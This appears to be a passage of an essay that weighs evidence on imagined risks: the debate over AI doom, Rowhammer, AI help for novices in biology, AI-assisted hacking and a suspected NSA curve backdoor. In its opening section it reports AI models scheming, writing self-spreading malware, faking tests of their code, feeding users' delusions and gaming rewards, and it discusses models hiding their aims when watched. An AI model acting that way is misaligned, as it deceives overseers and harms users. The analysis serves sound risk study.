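Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six cases, including an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware, a Claude model that faked tests of its code, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that fed their users' delusions. They argue that a theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases, and that the cases count against the theory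 that AI is easy to make nice.

Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do everything on the list. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line rebuttal, S.K. gives a stranger example: GPT-4o kept returning to spirals and got users to post about them online. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since Germans with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis. Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien, so both are sorting the cases after seeing them. They could agree on criteria now and have judges who don't know the theories sort the next 20 incidents.

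The two sides also disagree about strange behaviour in response to unusual inputs, such as text designed to make a model break its rules. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect that superintelligent systems will have to face inputs chosen by an adversary. This is one of their weakest points, since people already attack AI agents for money. S.K. adds that Grok went wrong without anyone tricking it, after an xAI employee wrote it a careless instruction.

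#### A Ponzi scheme and a coin

Yudkowsky had answered the general charge in a parable, *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, published in 2024, before the book. In it, a salesman for a Ponzi scheme boasts that everyone who invested has got back 144 per cent after two years. A critic thinks the scheme will collapse but can't say when, so the salesman calls the critic's view unfalsifiable and his own empirical. The critic answers that nobody has observed next year's payments, and that the step from past payments to future ones is itself a theory.

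The critic adds that being easier to refute doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. For example, the claim that a coin found in the street always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, but no more likely to be true.

That is correct, and it answers the crude version of the charge. But the coin also shows that evidence can count against a theory without refuting it. Ten heads in a row are possible with a fair coin, but they are 1,024 times as likely with one that always lands heads. Similarly, if a Ponzi scheme has an even chance of collapsing in any two years and an honest fund never collapses, each two years of survival doubles the odds that the fund is honest. An investor who initially put the odds of fraud at 99 to 1 should think the fund more likely honest than not if it survives 14 years.

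Anyone who cites AI misbehaviour as support for a theory must also count its absence as evidence against the theory. Suppose one theory gives a 90 per cent chance that a new model will misbehave badly in strange situations, and its rival gives 60 per cent. If the model does misbehave, that favours the first theory by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't, that favours the rival by 40 to 10, or 4 to 1.

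Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable way to meet this condition. They expect AI systems to be pleasant in ordinary use whichever theory is right, so they tell readers to look at strange and high-pressure situations. This is a real commitment, but they don't hold to it firmly. Some Claude models have resisted attempts to retrain them to be harmful, which is a kind of good conduct in an unusual situation. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this weak evidence because a model with some brittle substitute for harmlessness would also resist. That is a good reason to give the evidence less weight, but not to dismiss it.

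Another defence avoids the problem by giving up the evidence. The essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models don't show the predicted problems, and infers that they aren't the kind of system the predictions were about. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't cite the website's six cases either. It has also become harder to defend now that language models prove major theorems and carry out long projects in teams.

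#### Whether repairs carry over

The most important disagreement may be about whether people can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe as cars and planes did, through use, failure and correction. They think people will find and fix problems during a long middle period when AI systems are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the critical step is from systems that can't defeat humanity to systems that can, because people can test a repair only before that step but need it to work afterwards.

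People can test part of this, though not the final step, by checking whether a repair made to one generation of models still works in the next. Nobody has tried to correct an AI system that was able to overpower its makers, so the optimists are extrapolating too.

S.K. makes a similar point about the lack of murderous plots. No known model can survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to do either would gain nothing by trying. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and its rivals all predict no serious attempts today, and the absence of attempts doesn't favour any of these theories over the others.

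The table separates the parts of the case by what they imply about present systems.

| Part of the case | What it implies about present systems | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves behaviour that nobody intended | New models still misbehave in unusual situations, despite efforts to stop them | Correct, at rates that differ greatly between models |
| The resulting drives are alien | Some misbehaviour is unlike anything people do | Disputed, for lack of agreed criteria |
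| Repairs to weak systems fail on strong ones | Repairs to one generation often fail in the next | Mixed |
| A capable system hides its aims until it can win | Models act differently when they think nobody is watching | Hard to test, because models often recognise tests |
| A superintelligent system would kill everyone | Nothing | None |

The charge of unfalsifiability therefore holds for the last row but not the first. But the first row gives the theory only modest support, because rival theories predicted the same thing. Barnett and colleagues themselves name flattery and cheating for reward among the most plausible risks. One of their readers pointed out that researchers knew about such cheating long before Yudkowsky wrote about AI. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

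The claim in the last row may be true even though it can't be tested, and the argument for it may be good. But the book's title states its conclusion as certain, and that certainty depends on the claims in every row. On present evidence, no one should be sure that catastrophe will happen or that ordinary repair will prevent it.

### Rowhammer

Enough time has passed to see how some imagined attacks turned out. lc's main example was Rowhammer. A memory chip stores data as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and a program that reads one row repeatedly and very fast can change the data in neighbouring rows. An attacker might use this to alter memory that the program isn't allowed to access. The first researchers to publish on it, in 2014, tested 129 memory modules and found the fault in 110.

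lc presented Rowhammer as an overrated attack. Such discoveries, in this account, mostly fail in practice because of small technical details, chosen by engineers at companies such as Amazon who had thought about attackers.

That was already too strong as a general claim, because Google researchers had used Rowhammer to take control of some laptops in 2015. Manufacturers then built defences into newer memory, and researchers kept attacking it. In 2025 a team from Google and ETH Zurich produced Phoenix. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5, the current type of memory. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that the attack took as little as 109 seconds with default settings, and that the team changed bits on all 15 chips it tested. Phoenix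 worked by hammering the memory at times when the defence was not checking for it.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a later attack that starts on an Nvidia graphics card and gives the attacker unrestricted control of the computer it is plugged into.

Rowhammer can therefore work on ordinary computers. But lc's claim was mainly about what *usually* happens, and the evidence supports that claim better. *FlippyRAM*, a large study of real systems, found that a fully automated attack worked on 12.5 per cent of them, fewer than laboratory experiments had suggested. The researchers still consider that enough to make the attack practical for criminals, and they think solving either of two technical problems could double the share. At 12.5 per cent, a thief who needs one particular computer would fail seven times in eight, but one who can use any of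 ten has about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable (1 − 0.875¹⁰).

The new demonstrations don't show whether anyone will use Rowhammer outside research. No such use became publicly known in the decade after its discovery, perhaps because criminals had easier methods. The demonstrations also don't settle whether Rowhammer works against a well-run cloud service, the setting lc had in mind.

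### Help for novices in biology

Many people have warned that an AI system could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers cannot demonstrate this in full, so they test whether AI helps novices with safer laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues ran such a test, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

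This is good evidence against the strong claim that those models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Suppose the trial had two groups of about 76 and 5 per cent of novices would succeed without AI. If AI doubled that to 10 per cent, the trial would miss the difference about four times in five. AI would have to raise the success rate to nearly 20 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. A doubling would still matter a great deal when estimating the risk of an epidemic because, other things being equal, it would double the number of people able to start one.

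The trial also tested older models than the ones people now use, as any laboratory trial does, because it takes months to run and publish. Applying its results to the models of late 2026 means assuming that eighteen months of progress made little difference to laboratory work, and the record of forecasts about AI gives no reason to assume that. The trial found one link in the chain weaker than many people feared, but it did not cover the other steps a weapon needs, such as getting hold of the materials.

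### Cyberattacks with AI

People warned that AI would make familiar hacking attacks cheaper and more common, and that it would bring new kinds of attack that existing defences couldn't stop. They often treated these two warnings as one.

No trial was needed here because real criminal attacks provided the evidence. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Reported breaches also rose in Japan. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a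 month in the spring. That is roughly an eightfold rise in the daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

So the first warning was right, but the second has not come true in the attacks the British agency has seen. The agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

That judgement is less comforting than it sounds. If good practice stops 99 attacks in 100 and the number of attacks rises eightfold, eight times as many get through. Many organisations don't follow good practice. The agency can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a truly new method would be harder to notice. OpenAI's agents had already shown in July that AI can find and use unknown flaws when it has enough computing power. The autumn's evidence shows what criminals found worth doing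 with the tools they could afford, and those tools are improving.

A company like the one with the payments agent should install its updates sooner and expect far more forged invoices. These ordinary risks are better reasons to spend money than a story about an attack that nobody could stop.

### The suspected backdoor in elliptic curves

The last case is a suspicion that lasted more than two decades. Much of the internet's encryption uses *elliptic curves*, mathematical curves on which a certain problem is very hard to solve. Some curves are weaker than others, so it matters who picks them. For an American standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied several curves and the "seed" numbers used to generate them. A scrambling function turned each seed into a curve, so the agency couldn't choose a weak curve first and then find a seed to match.

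But the NSA could have cheated in another way. If it knew of a weakness that nobody else had discovered, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. It never explained where the seeds came from, and they looked random, as they would have whether or not it had cheated. Nobody could demonstrate a backdoor or rule one out.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had worked out in under half an hour how the curves' seeds were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. People had spent years searching for a joke phrase instead, because an NSA employee had mistakenly recalled that the seeds came from one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

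The discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Suppose the secret weakness affects one curve in a trillion. If the NSA could choose seeds freely, it would need about a trillion attempts to find a weak curve. But if the generator starts from a clock that counts seconds, there are only about 31.5 million starting points in a year. If each gives one curve, the chance that any of them is weak is about 0.003 per cent.

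A search could still have found a curve with a more common weakness. A weakness that affects one curve in a million would turn up about 30 times among that year's starting points. But mathematicians have studied these curves for decades, and the more common a weakness is, the more surprising it would be that none of them had found it.

The suspicion was reasonable while it lasted, since a secretive agency had a motive and the means. It also turned out to be easier to test than anyone had thought. The NSA could have prevented the suspicion by recording and publishing how it made the seeds, which would have taken almost no effort in 2000.

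### The choice of cases

Rowhammer works on some computers, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks happened. The biology trial found no clear effect, and the backdoor probably never existed. One could easily conclude from these four cases that about half of imagined attacks are real.

That conclusion would be worthless. Even if the four were a random sample, two out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. They aren't random, because they are all famous, which favours attacks that alarmed people, and all have recent evidence, which excludes unresolved suspicions. The list also omits attacks that nobody had imagined.

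Someone who picked the case of Dual_EC_DRBG instead of the elliptic curves would conclude that people should trust their suspicions of the NSA. The NSA had promoted this random number generator, and in 2007 two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. The American standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents greatly strengthened suspicion of the NSA.

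Sceptics of AI risk often cite past alarms that came to nothing. The blog Astral Codex Ten objects that such an example proves only that the other side can be wrong. The objection applies equally to people who worry about AI risk and cite a past warning that was ignored.

A count of all the predictions from some fixed source would be more useful, but no such count seems to exist for imagined attacks on or by AI systems. The closest thing for AI in general is *2025 in AI predictions*, a list that marks dated forecasts as true or false. It marks as probably false one person's forecast that a serious AI incident in 2025 would cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. But most of the entries are about abilities rather than attacks, and the list includes only predictions that somebody happened to collect.

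The list also shows that marking a forecast true or false can hide how close it came. One forecaster expected a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 37.2 per cent, so the forecast was false. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. The forecast was roughly a year too early, which, for someone deciding when to build a defence, is a very different mistake from expecting something that never happens.

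Warnings of catastrophe are even harder to score, because many have no date. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for the harm it warned of, and neither did that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

Computer security comes closer to a proper count. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones, about 1.4 per cent, covers everything in a public catalogue, not only the flaws that became famous. But flaws are usually catalogued after somebody finds them in real software, so the ratio leaves out attacks that people only imagined, which presumably come true less often.

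A similar count for AI could start with every attack proposed in one year's papers at a few conferences. Somebody would record what each paper claimed, including whether the attack was possible, likely or already happening. Five years later, people who hadn't written the papers would check which attacks someone had demonstrated, which ones criminals had used, and how much damage the attacks had done. They would also count the serious incidents from those five years that involved attacks nobody had proposed.
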